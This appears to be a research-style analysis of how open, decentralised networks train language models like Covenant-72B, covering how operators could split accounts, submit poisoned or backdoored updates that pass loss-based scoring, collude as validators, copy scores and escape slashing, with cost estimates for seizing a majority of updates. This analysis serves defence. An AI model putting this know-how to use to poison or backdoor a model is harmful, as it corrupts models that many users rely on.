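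The calculation also assumes that an operator must divide its machines between accounts, which Gauntlet may not enforce. Contributors can train on more than their assigned text. An operator could therefore train one update on the text assigned to two accounts, make a slightly altered copy, and upload one version from each account. Each version should do better on its own account's assigned text than on random text, and μ records only whether it did, not by how much. If both accounts get the full score, squaring offers no protection and the operator's weight doubles.

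An H100 with time to process 800,000 tokens in a round could cover two standard assignments this way. The trick should get harder with more accounts, because each account's text makes up a smaller part of the training and the difference between assigned and random text becomes harder to detect. Lidin and colleagues say the assigned text should solve the problem of duplicate uploads, but they don't report testing this against an operator who trains on several assignments at once. The trick would fail under BTARD because a validator recomputes the exact gradient for each account's own examples.

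### More accounts bring more influence

Someone who wants to change the model has a stronger reason to use several accounts, because the shared update weights each of the 15 selected accounts equally. An operator with one account controls at most 1/15 of the update, however many GPUs it has, but with eight selected accounts it controls 8/15, a majority. These shares also follow directly from the published formulas.

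Suppose an operator has eight GPUs, 14 other contributors have one each, and a is 1. In a round that pays $100, the operator would earn about $82 with one account but only $36 with eight. Under the squared payment, a saboteur therefore loses $46 a round by using eight accounts, provided its machines are slightly better than the others' and win all eight places. If a is ½, the operator earns $36 either way, so the additional influence costs it nothing.

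Weighting the updates by pay would remove this reason to split, but it would let the operator in the example control 82% of the update from a single account, which equal weights prevent. Under either scheme, an operator with a large enough share of the computing power can still dominate the model.

The eight accounts would have to send good updates to win their places, but they could keep those places for a while after turning hostile. With 15 accounts selected and five tested, at least ten of the 15 updates in any round entered the model without a loss test. The top 15 went through the quick checks every round, but a harmful update passes those if it arrives on time, in the right format, and from a contributor with an up-to-date copy of the model. Validators would also test each account less often as more registered. With five tests a round, they would test an account every five rounds on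 average if there were 25 accounts, and every 20 rounds if there were 100.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two of the remaining risks. A malicious contributor may evade the scoring entirely, for example by inserting a backdoor that doesn't raise the loss on ordinary text. A contributor may also get one bad update into the model before its score falls, and even after rescaling, that update gets a full 1/15 of the weight. Lidin and colleagues considered more sophisticated defences from research on Byzantine contributors but rejected them because many were resource-intensive or slowed training.

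### What changed in Covenant-72B

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues kept the basic design of Gauntlet but strengthened some parts. An account now received a negative score if its update improved the model more on random text than on the text it was assigned. They also scaled updates relative to their median size. If five updates have sizes 9, 10, 11, 12 and 1,000, the last is cut to about 11. As in Templar-1B, this limits how much one account can change the model, but not the direction of the change.

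The hardware requirement of eight B200s probably changed the incentive to split machines across accounts as well. The standard settings gave every contributor the same amount of work, 30 steps on batches of 192 text samples. If the operator with 80 B200s from the earlier example used these settings, it would gain little from putting all its machines behind one account. With ten accounts it would deserve ten times the pay, but it would also hold half of the 20 places in the shared update.

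The finished model was far better than earlier ones trained over the internet. The table shows accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). The last two models listed were trained in data centres.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8% | 32.7% | 70.3% |
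| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1% | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8% | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, after training on little more than half as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models used different data and training recipes. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text was ordinary web text, but the last 14.2 billion tokens were a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.

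These results are good evidence that an open network can train a competent model of this size and attract enough expensive hardware to do it. However, fewer contributors took part than the original schedule needed, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend training to reach their target amount of text.

The results are much weaker evidence of resistance to attack. Lidin and colleagues report no experiment in which they attacked the run or a copy of it. A model can score well on every benchmark in the table and still have a backdoor, and a run that nobody seriously tried to sabotage would have produced the same scores.

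The participation figures don't show how many attacks there were, either. On average, 24.4 accounts submitted updates in each round, but the shared update included only 16.9 of them. That is below the limit of 20, so the validator probably left places empty in many rounds while rejecting submissions. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out work that seemed poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. They don't break down the 7.5 rejections per round by cause, and these could have come mostly from free-riders or mostly from honest operators with slow connections.

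A mild attack could also have passed for an ordinary training problem. Late in the run, after about 110,000 local steps, the loss and several other measures stopped improving as they should. Lidin and colleagues reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Such plateaus are common, and nothing suggests that an attacker caused this one. But a coalition that slowed progress slightly in every round would have produced much the same curve, and no one could have told the two apart from the loss or the payment records.

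## Who checks the validators?

Gauntlet's scores are only as reliable as the validators who compute them. A corrupt validator can inflate the scores of its own contributors or, if that looks too obvious, agree with another validator that each will inflate the scores of the other's contributors. A lazy validator can skip the tests and copy scores that others have published.

Dishonest scoring is hard to prove because honest validators also disagree. Gauntlet's loss tests are noisy, so if one validator ranks an account fifth and another ranks it twelfth, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is noise or a bribe.

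A network can depend less on any one validator by having several score the same contributors and combining their scores. Bittensor, which hosted Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, does this with a procedure called Yuma consensus. In the published design of Gauntlet, this procedure determines how Bittensor divides the pay, but not which updates enter the model.

### One validator selects the updates

For simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the most stake choose the contributors. This validator publishes the list of those selected and supplies the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. An attacker can therefore control the model by holding the largest single stake, whereas controlling pay requires a majority of all stake. A corrupt validator could give eight of the list's 15 places, a majority, to its own accounts.

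Contributors do the averaging themselves, so in principle they could ignore a rigged list. But anyone who averages a different set of files soon fails the synchronisation check, so contributors would have to agree on another list and all switch to it together.

Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise both tasks. Covenant-72B still left the selection to a validator.

### How Yuma consensus clips a score

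Bittensor consists of subnets, separate markets that each have their own task, contributors and validators. Every validator on a subnet divides a total score of 1 among the contributors. Its influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out how the blockchain turns these scores into pay:

1. For each contributor, it finds the consensus score, the highest score that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support. κ is normally 0.5, which makes this a median weighted by stake.
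2. It clips any higher score to the consensus score and leaves lower ones alone.
3. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. Each contributor's pay is proportional to its total.
4. It gives each validator a bond with each contributor, equal to the validator's share of that contributor's total.
5. It pays each validator according to how much its contributors earn. A validator with a 30% bond in a contributor that earns 10% of the contributors' pay gets 3% of the validators' pay from that bond.

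The bond is a running average, typically weighted 10% to the latest round and 90% to earlier rounds. A validator who recognises a good newcomer early builds up a bond before the others and earns more for a while. Once bonds have settled, a validator's pay under the default settings is proportional to its stake multiplied by the part of its score that remains after clipping.

In this example, four validators, A, B, C and D, hold 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% of the stake. Three contributors, X, Y and Z, deserve scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. D secretly owns Z. Each round pays $50 to the contributors and $50 to the validators, since Bittensor splits the money equally between the two groups.

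| | All four score honestly | D gives Z a score of 1 | A and D both give Z a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus scores for X, Y, Z | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Pay of X, Y, Z | $25, $20, $5 | $24.40, $19.50, $6.10 | $0, $0, $50 |
| Pay of A, B, C, D | $17.50, $12.50, $10, $10 | $21.30, $15.20, $12.20, $1.20 | $29.40, $2.10, $1.70, $16.80 |

When D cheats alone, only 20% of the stake supports a high score for Z, so the blockchain clips D's score for Z from 1 to 0.1. Z still gains a little because D gave X and Y scores of zero, and clipping doesn't raise low scores. But D loses most of its own pay, and the combined income of D and Z falls from $15 to about $7.30. Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, a word that usually means confiscating stake, but D keeps its staked tokens.

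When A joins in, 55% of the stake supports a score of 1 for Z, so the blockchain doesn't clip it. The honest validators B and C are now in the minority, so the blockchain clips their scores for X and Y to zero. The colluders and their contributor collect about $96 of the $100, and B and C lose pay for scoring honestly.

Colluders who start with less than half of the stake may still reach a majority, because rewards add to stake. Bittensor simulated this with networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. If honest validators agreed perfectly, their side kept its share of the stake as long as honest contributors did at least 60% of the useful work. This minimum rose to 67% when scores typically differed from the average by a fifth, and to 73% when they differed by two-fifths. Inflated scores are harder to detect when honest scores vary,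 as were the false updates that Baruch and colleagues kept within the normal spread.

Bittensor reports that real subnets usually fall between those last two cases. It concludes that an attacker with 40% of the stake, whose contributors do at least 30% of the useful work, can eventually gain a majority when disagreement is high. This attack is less demanding than taking over Bitcoin, which requires more than half of the computing power.

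Changing κ doesn't remove the problem. At 0.6, the rule gives no protection when honest validators hold less than 60% of the stake, and at 0.4, a smaller coalition can get its inflated scores accepted.

### Copying other validators' scores

Testing updates costs money, and for years a validator on Bittensor could earn more by copying other validators' scores than by testing. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who waited for the others' scores to appear, worked out the consensus and submitted it as their own.

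Three honest validators with equal stakes might give two contributors scores of 0.3 and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. The consensus is 0.4 and 0.6. After clipping, the middle validator keeps its full total of 1, and the other two keep 0.9 each. A fourth validator with the same stake, which tests nothing and submits 0.4 and 0.6, also keeps the full 1 and earns 11% more than each of the two outer validators. By copying the consensus, it can do this every time, without the honest validators' risk of landing away from the middle.

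Copiers also gain influence, because token holders delegate to whichever validator pays them the most. If enough validators copy, a few honest ones do all the testing, even though the records show dozens of validators in close agreement.

To deter validators from copying each other's scores, Bittensor has them submit encrypted scores, which are decrypted automatically after a set delay. A copier can therefore see only old scores, which will be far from the new consensus if contributors' performance has changed since then.

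The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, tested the idea in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), using past scores from 30 subnets. It simulated a validator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest consensus it could see, and lengthened the delay in steps of 72 minutes, up to about a day. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's earnings per token below the median validator's, and on five of these a single step was enough. On the other ten, the copier stayed ahead at every delay tested.

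Even where the delay worked, copying remained more profitable than giving up. A copier who gives up can delegate its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings, so copying is the better choice unless it earns less than 82% of the median. Copiers' earnings didn't fall that low on any subnet, and on five of the subnets where the delay helped, a copier could still earn about 95% of the median. The test also used less than two days of history, which is short for judging a one-day delay.

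Opentensor's mathematical result is limited too. It shows that copying loses in a constructed case where the right scores switch at random between two possibilities and testing takes few enough resources. It covers a single round, and Opentensor lists extending it to repeated rounds as an open problem. Opentensor's follow-up, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes adjusting how quickly bonds change for each contributor so that copiers lose more.

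Delay doesn't help if the right scores hardly change. Bittensor advises subnet owners to design tasks on which contributors must keep improving. That may be difficult in a training run, where the operators with the best hardware tend to keep ranking highest. Gauntlet's ratings also build up over many rounds, so an old ranking may be a good guess at the current one. With longer delays, a new contributor may also lose its place before its good scores count.

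Encryption also hides scores only from validators who aren't working together. Two validators can share their scores privately before submitting them, and an operator with five validator accounts can test once and submit the same result from each account.

Occasionally testing validators with items whose correct score is already known might also work against collusion. Opentensor mentions this idea but leaves it for future work. If one item in 100 is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about 100 times what a validator gains from one dishonest score. A training network could use copied files or deliberately harmful updates as tests. But somebody has to prepare the tests in secret, and a validator who bribes that person will pass all of them.

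### Who holds the stake?

All these protections assume that colluders can't easily gather half of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how widely stake was spread, using 6.7 million daily records from all 64 active subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Their share was below half on only three subnets. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake. Rewards were less concentrated than stake, and the top 1% received about 24% of them on the median subnet.

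Percentages of wallets somewhat overstate how concentrated stake is, because the total includes contributors, who can work without holding much stake. Lui and Sun also report the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which depends much less on small wallets. Its median was 0.089, the same as if 11 owners held equal stakes. Six such owners could outvote the other five, so the concentration is still severe. It was worst on small, recently opened subnets, where a new training run would probably start.

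If one owner holds several wallets, control is more concentrated than the figures show. A validator's wallet may contain tokens from thousands of delegators, who could in principle move them elsewhere.

Lui and Sun then compared stake, reward and performance, using correlations that run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
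| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.5 |
| Contributors | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. The figures for validators are expected, because the formula multiplies their pay by their stake. But the formula for contributors' pay doesn't include the contributor's own stake. High pay may explain some of the correlation, since contributors who earn a lot and keep their tokens staked end up with large stakes.

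Lui and Sun also used a weak measure of contributors' performance, called trust. According to Bittensor's formulas, trust is the fraction of a contributor's score left after clipping, so it measures agreement among validators rather than the quality of the work. When all four validators in the earlier example score honestly, X, Y and Z all have a trust of 1, although X does five times as much useful work as Z. The weak correlation between trust and reward therefore doesn't show that good work went unpaid.

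For the same reason, their proposals to pay contributors more for higher trust could backfire. When A and D collude, Z has a trust of 1 and X and Y each have 0, so the bonus would go to Z, the colluders' contributor.

The day after these records end, a Bittensor upgrade let token holders decide, through their staking, how much new money each subnet receives. Previously, the 64 largest validators decided this. Lui and Sun, whose figures describe the old system, expected the change to affect concentration.

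### Capping stake without knowing the owners

Lui and Sun's main remedy is to cap the stake that the network counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. They also tested concave rules, such as using the square root or logarithm of each stake, which reduce large stakes proportionally more than small ones. These rules made a majority only two to three times harder to assemble.

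The calculation assumes that large holders would leave their tokens where they were. In the historical data nobody had a reason to split a stake across wallets, but under a cap everyone above it would. Take an owner with 100 tokens and a cap of 10 tokens per account:

| Rule | Voting weight with one account | With ten accounts of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stake | 100 | 100 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 100 |
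| Square root | 10 | 32 |
| Logarithm of (1 + stake) | 4.6 | 24 |

A holder can evade the cap completely by splitting tokens across accounts. Under the square-root rule, 100 accounts with one token each would together have the full weight of 100 tokens. With a percentile cap, each new account below the cap also tends to lower it, which reduces the voting weight of large holders who haven't split.

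Only proportional voting gives an owner no reason to split their stake across accounts, just as proportional pay removes the reason to split machines. But it also gives the richest owners the most votes. A network can limit their power only if it can tell which accounts share an owner, which requires an identity check. Registration fees or a limited number of validator places would make splitting more expensive, but the richest owners, whose votes a cap is meant to limit, can best afford the fees.

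### Paying validators for agreement

When nobody knows the correct score, a network can still pay validators for reports that help predict other validators' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005, and Opentensor suggests it for tasks such as judging images.

In a simple case, validators report whether each update is good or bad. Half of all updates are good, and each validator's test is right 80% of the time, so two honest validators agree on 68% of updates. The network treats each report as a forecast that another validator, chosen at random, has a 68% chance of reporting the same, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Under a standard scoring rule, the payment is about 80 cents if the two reports match and 8 cents if they don't.

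If its colleague is honest, a validator averages 56 cents for reporting honestly and 31 cents for reporting the opposite of what it saw. But if both agree to call every update good, their reports always match, and they collect 80 cents each time without testing anything.

A later scheme by Shnayder and colleagues (2016) removes the profit from this particular trick. It rewards two validators when they agree about the same update, then subtracts a penalty if their reports on two different updates also agree. If the reward and penalty are each $1, honest validators average 68 cents in rewards and 50 cents in penalties, for a net gain of 18 cents. Two validators who call every update good earn nothing, because they always agree and the penalty cancels the reward.

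Colluders can respond with a slightly better plan, such as calling an update good whenever its file's digital fingerprint ends in an even digit. They would then always agree about the same update but only half the time about different ones, earning an average of 50 cents. Peer prediction can make honesty the best response when the other validators are honest, but it can't tell whether validators agree because they observed the same thing or because they follow the same secret rule.

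Opentensor only sketches how these schemes might work on Bittensor. It notes an obstacle: Bittensor divides a fixed sum each round, while peer prediction normally lets the organiser choose the payments.

Training networks may not need peer prediction to check ordinary scores, because a second machine can repeat a validator's loss test and compare the results, as an auditor does with a contributor's work. The network would have to choose the test text at random after the upload deadline and keep a record of it. Repeating the test would expose invented scores but would not detect backdoors.

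### Who controls the rules?

Yuma consensus is a program, and whoever can change the program can overrule every validator. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control changes to the protocol, and token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any change needs only two of the three keys, and that the foundation has not disclosed who holds them. The Rao Foundation runs the computers that add new blocks to the chain, and only approved operators can run them.

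This concentration of power became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the team behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had co-written the Gauntlet paper with Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, and others. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* (in German), Dare called the network "decentralisation theatre" and accused Steeves of exercising far more control than its public image suggested. Covenant AI said that its subnets had lost their token payments, that it had lost its moderator rights, and that Steeves had pressured the team by visibly selling tokens during the conflict. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of these claims.

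The price of Bittensor's token fell by roughly a fifth. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* repeats a social media user's claim, also unverified, that Covenant AI had sold 37,000 tokens, worth more than $10 million.

Steeves responded within a week of the price fall with a plan to change who controls a subnet, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), a company blog post. Ownership of a subnet and votes over it would depend on tokens that holders lock up for a period. This matters for validation because a subnet's owner sets the rules for scoring contributors. The plan would protect a team from losing its subnet at one person's discretion, but might let a wealthy outsider take the subnet over by locking up more tokens.

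In June, Steeves conceded that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises his defence that decentralising too early would lock in a mediocre design, and that Bitcoin's founder also kept control for the first two and a half years. The admission supports Covenant AI's general complaint about the network but doesn't establish that Steeves suspended anyone's payments.

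Steeves stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026, but Blockworks lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation, so he still works for the organisation that runs the block-producing computers. His roadmap aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a system for other groups to review decisions by the three key holders. Bittensor had not released this system as of June, and the review will have no effect until those groups have members.

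## Can the cost of entry protect the integrity of a run?

A network that can't tell who its contributors are can still make accounts expensive. It can charge a fee, hold a refundable stake or one that it may confiscate, or demand computing work. The table shows what each option would cost an honest contributor and a saboteur whom the network catches and bans, over three months at an interest rate of 5% a year.

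| Cost of entry | Honest contributor loses | Banned saboteur loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refundable stake of $1,000 | $12.50 in interest | $12.50 in interest |
| Slashable stake of $1,000 | $12.50 in interest | $1,000 plus interest |
| Computing that costs $1,000 | $1,000, less any pay | $1,000, less any pay |

Of the four entry requirements, only the slashable stake costs a saboteur more than it costs an honest contributor. The other three limit how many accounts an operator can afford, but they don't punish someone who attacks once and never comes back.

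### How large must a stake be?

Suppose a round of honest work costs a contributor c and pays r. Cheating reduces the cost by g. The network catches a cheat with probability p and then withholds the round's pay and confiscates a stake S. The expected profits are:

- honest work: r − c
- cheating: (1 − p)r − pS − (c − g)

Honest work is more profitable when

p(S + r) > g

If cheating saves $1 a round, each round pays $1.20 and the network catches 5% of false work, the stake must be more than $18.80 to make cheating unprofitable. A cheat is caught once in 20 rounds on average and saves $20 over those rounds, so getting caught must cost more than $20. The lost pay accounts for $1.20 of that, and the stake must cover the rest.

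A saboteur may also gain something outside the network, such as a payment from a competitor. If undetected sabotage is worth V, the condition becomes

p(S + r) > g + (1 − p)V

With V at $10,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the stake has to be about $190,000. More frequent audits reduce it:

| Chance of catching the sabotage | Stake needed when V is $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $990,000 |
| 5% | $190,000 |
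| 20% | $40,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |

An attack that takes several rounds is easier to deter. If a saboteur needs five false rounds and the network audits 5% of all rounds, the chance of catching at least one false round is about 23%, and a stake of about $34,000 is enough to deter the attack. However, the formula assumes that a saboteur who gets caught gains nothing. If the poisoned update stays in the model after the audit, the saboteur gets the $10,000 even if caught, and the stake needed in the single-round example rises to about $200,000.

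The network can estimate g from the price of computing, but it has no way to determine V. A stake large enough to stop free-riders may therefore be far too small to stop a saboteur.

If the network can't detect an attack, p is zero, so the left side of the condition is also zero and no stake, however large, can deter the attack. This applies to attacks that audits miss, such as keeping deviations within the audit's tolerance, poisoning the agreed dataset beforehand, or adding poisoned text where contributors may choose their own data.

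Large stakes also make false accusations ruinous. If honest work costs $1 and pays $1.20, the profit is 20 cents a round. With a stake of $18.80, honest contributors still profit on average as long as the network wrongly punishes them in fewer than 1% of rounds. With a stake of $190,000, the limit is about one round in 950,000. If the network audits 5% of rounds, fewer than one in 47,500 audits of honest contributors can end in a wrongful punishment. That would be hard to achieve when different GPUs give slightly different results.

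### When one operator owns the checkers

An operator with many accounts can reduce p by checking its own work. Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing*, an undated company blog post, proposes giving each task to three randomly chosen machines and slashing any machine whose answer differs from the other two. An operator that controls two of the three machines can submit matching false answers and get an honest third machine slashed.

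Crynux calculates the stake that makes cheating break even as

s = Pk/(1 − P)

where P is the chance that the operator gets at least two of the three places and k is the price of the task. For a ten-cent task, the stake is only about $3.50 if the operator holds 900 of 1,000 machines, and about $372 if it holds 990.

These figures assume that the operator always cheats. An operator that can see which tasks its machines have received can choose to cheat only when two of them get the same task, and work honestly the rest of the time. It then never loses a stake, however large the stake is. With 100 of 1,000 machines, it could cheat this way on about 2.8% of tasks. Crynux mentions a version in which the operator abandons a task when only one of its machines gets it, and says careful engineering could solve such problems. A simple penalty for abandoning tasks wouldn't stop an operator that completes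 those tasks honestly.

### Which networks confiscate stake?

The Ethereum blockchain requires its validators to lock up stake. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide, Ethereum slashes validators, confiscating part of their stake, only for breaking very specific rules. The penalty is light for an isolated offence and severe when many validators offend within a short time. Participants who report the evidence earn a reward.

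A similar scale could help a training network, since a single failed audit may come from a rounding difference, while 11 failures in one round look more like an attack. But it would only lightly penalise a lone contributor who plants a backdoor, and it could ruin many honest contributors at once if a software update made all their results slightly wrong.

Descriptions of Bittensor differ on whether it slashes contributors. Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, the official guide to contributors' deposits, and the code in *collateral.rs* show that the blockchain doesn't confiscate deposits held on it, though it can leave them frozen indefinitely. It also doesn't determine whether a contributor has cheated. Taostats' *Miner collateral* adds that on-chain deposits are live on the main network but off by default, so each subnet has to switch them on.

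A Bittensor subnet can turn part of its registration fee into a deposit. In one of Bittensor's examples, registration costs 10 tokens, of which the newcomer loses one and locks up nine. For each token the account later earns, the blockchain releases 0.2 tokens of the deposit. The rest stays locked unless the subnet closes. If validators decide that an account is cheating, they stop scoring it, so it stops earning tokens and recovering its deposit.

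In the guide's own example, a cheat profits more with this deposit than with a plain fee, although the guide claims that the deposit deters cheats better. The cheat earns 80 tokens before the validators notice. With a plain fee of 10 tokens, the cheat's profit is 70. With the deposit, the blockchain has released all nine locked tokens by the time the cheat has earned 45, so the profit is 79 if the subnet's token keeps its value. For the same registration price, a deposit that is returned as the cheat earns can never leave the cheat worse off than a fee.

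The main advantage of a deposit is that honest contributors get most of it back. A subnet could therefore require a much larger deposit without driving them away, and the larger amount could deter cheats. Validators can also refuse to score accounts whose deposit falls below a set minimum, which keeps money at risk however much an account has earned.

A deposit protects a run only if the validators who decide when to freeze it are reliable. Where a few wallets hold most of a subnet's stake, as Lui and Sun found on many subnets, their owners could collude to keep scoring their own contributors and freeze the deposits of honest ones. They wouldn't receive the frozen tokens, which removes one motive for false accusations but also leaves no reward for exposing a cheat.

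Some accounts of slashing on Bittensor may refer to separate contracts that individual subnets use. Documentation from Lium, a subnet for renting GPUs, describes a contract that gives the subnet's owner the final say on whether to slash a contributor's deposit or refuse to return it. Deposits in such a contract can be confiscated even though the blockchain's own deposits are not.

There is less evidence about other training networks. The INTELLECT-2 report says that Prime Intellect's contributors receive penalties for invalid work, which could mean lost pay or a ban. Psyche's coordinating program removes machines that others report as unresponsive. Gensyn's Verde can prove which of two providers gave a false result, and a fair slashing rule needs that kind of proof, but Arun and colleagues do not specify the payments. These sources do not establish that Gensyn, Psyche or Prime Intellect has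 confiscated stake in a live training run. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues describe negative scores and exclusion from the average, neither of which takes money from a contributor.

### The price of a majority

Without slashing, an attacker's main expense is the hardware. An attacker needs 88 B200 GPUs to take a majority (11) of the 20 places in a full Covenant-72B round, and its updates must score well enough to displace honest ones. If the network had no limit on places and every honest contributor stayed, the attacker would need 17 places, or 136 GPUs, to outnumber the average of 16.9 honest contributors.

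Lidin and colleagues don't give a total running time, but their settings allow an estimate. Each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens a round, so 16.9 contributors would have needed about 5,500 rounds to process 1.1 trillion. At just over 21 minutes a round, that comes to 81 days without interruptions. The table assumes that renting a B200 costs between $3 and $6 an hour, and the totals are proportional to that price.

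| | One place (8 GPUs) | 11 places (88 GPUs) | 17 places (136 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $24–$48 | $264–$528 | $408–$816 |
| One day | $580–$1,150 | $6,300–$12,700 | $9,800–$19,600 |
| Whole run | $47,000–$93,000 | $0.5–$1.0 million | $0.8–$1.6 million |

An attacker may need to rent the machines for only eight days, with a week of honest work to build up a good score and then a day of sabotage. That would cost between $51,000 and $157,000. The actual cost could be higher if a week isn't enough to earn a high score or if so many B200s are hard to rent at once, and lower if the validator accepts copied work.

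The attacker also earns rewards during the honest period. Suppose the network's payments just cover the rent of 17 contributors, and the attacker adds 17 more. If everyone stays and all accounts earn the same, the payments cover half the attacker's rent, so holding a majority for the whole run costs the attacker a net $0.4 million to $0.8 million. If the lower pay drives honest operators away, the attacker's share grows and the net cost falls. Once they have all left, the attacker controls the run and the rewards cover its full rent.

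### Paying for security by the hour

The economist Eric Budish has made a related argument about Bitcoin. Miners keep joining until their costs roughly equal their rewards, so an attacker who wants to match their computing power must spend money about as fast as the network pays it out. If the network pays R an hour and the attack takes t hours, the attack costs about R × t before subtracting any rewards. To deter someone who would gain V, the network needs

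R > V/t

It must keep paying at this rate for as long as it wants protection, whereas the attacker has to pay only during the attack.

This would be expensive for a training run. If sabotage is worth $1 million and takes a day, R must be above $41,700 an hour, or about $81 million over 81 days. Hardware for 17 contributors costs between $408 and $816 an hour, so the network would have to pay roughly 50 to 100 times what the training itself costs. The extra money might also add little protection. In Bitcoin, higher rewards attract more machines, and an attacker has to match them all. In a run with 20 places, the attacker still needs only 11, unless more competition means that each place takes more hardware to win.

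A failed attack on a training run leaves the attacker's equipment usable. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) describes the idea that Bitcoin could respond to an attack by changing its hash function. Miners' specialised chips can do nothing else, so the change would make the attacker's chips worthless, along with those of honest miners. By contrast, a B200 GPU can train any other model after an attack, and an attacker who rented it can return it.

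Slashable stake is much cheaper for honest contributors because they get it back. Suppose each of the 20 places requires a deposit of $100,000. At 5% interest, tying up $2 million for 81 days costs the contributors about $22,000 in total. An attacker with 11 places could lose $1.1 million, provided the network can prove the attack while it still holds the deposits.

### What confiscation requires

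Budish and colleagues worked out when slashing can punish attackers without harming honest participants. Their model concerns attackers who make a blockchain confirm two conflicting records, for example to spend the same coins twice. Whether slashing can work depends on who stays online and how reliably messages arrive:

- If honest participants come and go, no protocol can guarantee targeted punishment of an attacker with at least half of the resources, even when messages arrive on time.
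- If honest participants are always online but messages can be delayed indefinitely, no protocol can guarantee punishment of an attacker with at least a third.
- If honest participants are always online and the delays have a known limit, slashing can work against attackers with less than two-thirds of the stake.

When participants can disappear, a newcomer may be unable to tell which of two groups was honest. If half of the participants secretly keep a separate record and publish it later, the newcomer sees two equally plausible histories. Punishing the group that published late would also punish honest participants who had lost their connection.

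These results are about blockchains and don't carry over directly to training. But the protocol that Budish and colleagues built for the most favourable case had to meet three requirements that apply to any slashing scheme. There must be proof of who is guilty, the proof must reach honest participants before the attacker can withdraw the stake, and those participants must then agree on the penalty.

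On a blockchain, two conflicting votes signed with the same key can prove misconduct. The closest equivalent in training is an audit showing that a contributor's result doesn't match their assigned work. A backdoor may leave no such mismatch. Even if someone later finds the backdoor in the finished model, tracing it to a single account could be very difficult, because training averaged many updates over thousands of rounds.

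Slashing is also harder to time in training. Budish and colleagues allow days or weeks for participants to communicate during an attack, and their work helps explain why Ethereum makes validators wait before they can withdraw stake. A backdoor may go unnoticed until people have used the model for months, so a training network would have to hold deposits long after the run ended to be able to slash them. By default, however, Bittensor releases the deposit as the contributor earns.

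Even on blockchains, researchers disagree about how much slashing helps when participants can make deals. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) cites a model by Kannan and Deb in which slashing raises the price of a bribery attack to at least a third of all stake. But the paper argues that self-interested participants can use a program on the blockchain to coordinate an attack, profit from spending coins twice and escape automatic slashing. The only effective response may then be what it calls social slashing, which relies on an authority outside the protocol. An open training network would have to choose that authority.

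### Attackers who want their work accepted

A more optimistic argument rests on contributors being paid only when the network accepts their work. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) shows that in such a setting, extra accounts may not help an attacker even when all but one of the accounts are fake.

In their model, a collector estimates a number from reports. Honest reports contain an error of at most Δ. The collector accepts the reports only if the gap between the highest and lowest is no more than ηΔ, where η is at least 2, and then uses the midpoint of those two reports as its estimate. The attacker wants the collector to accept the reports but get a wrong estimate. The collector announces η first, and the attacker then chooses its best response.

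Suppose the true value is 10, Δ is 1 and η is 3. The honest report can be anywhere from 9 to 11, so the highest false report that the collector is certain to accept is 12. If the honest report is 10.4 and a fake account sends 12, the estimate is 11.2. If 99 fake accounts send 12, the estimate is still 11.2, because only the highest and lowest reports count. An ordinary average would be almost 12.

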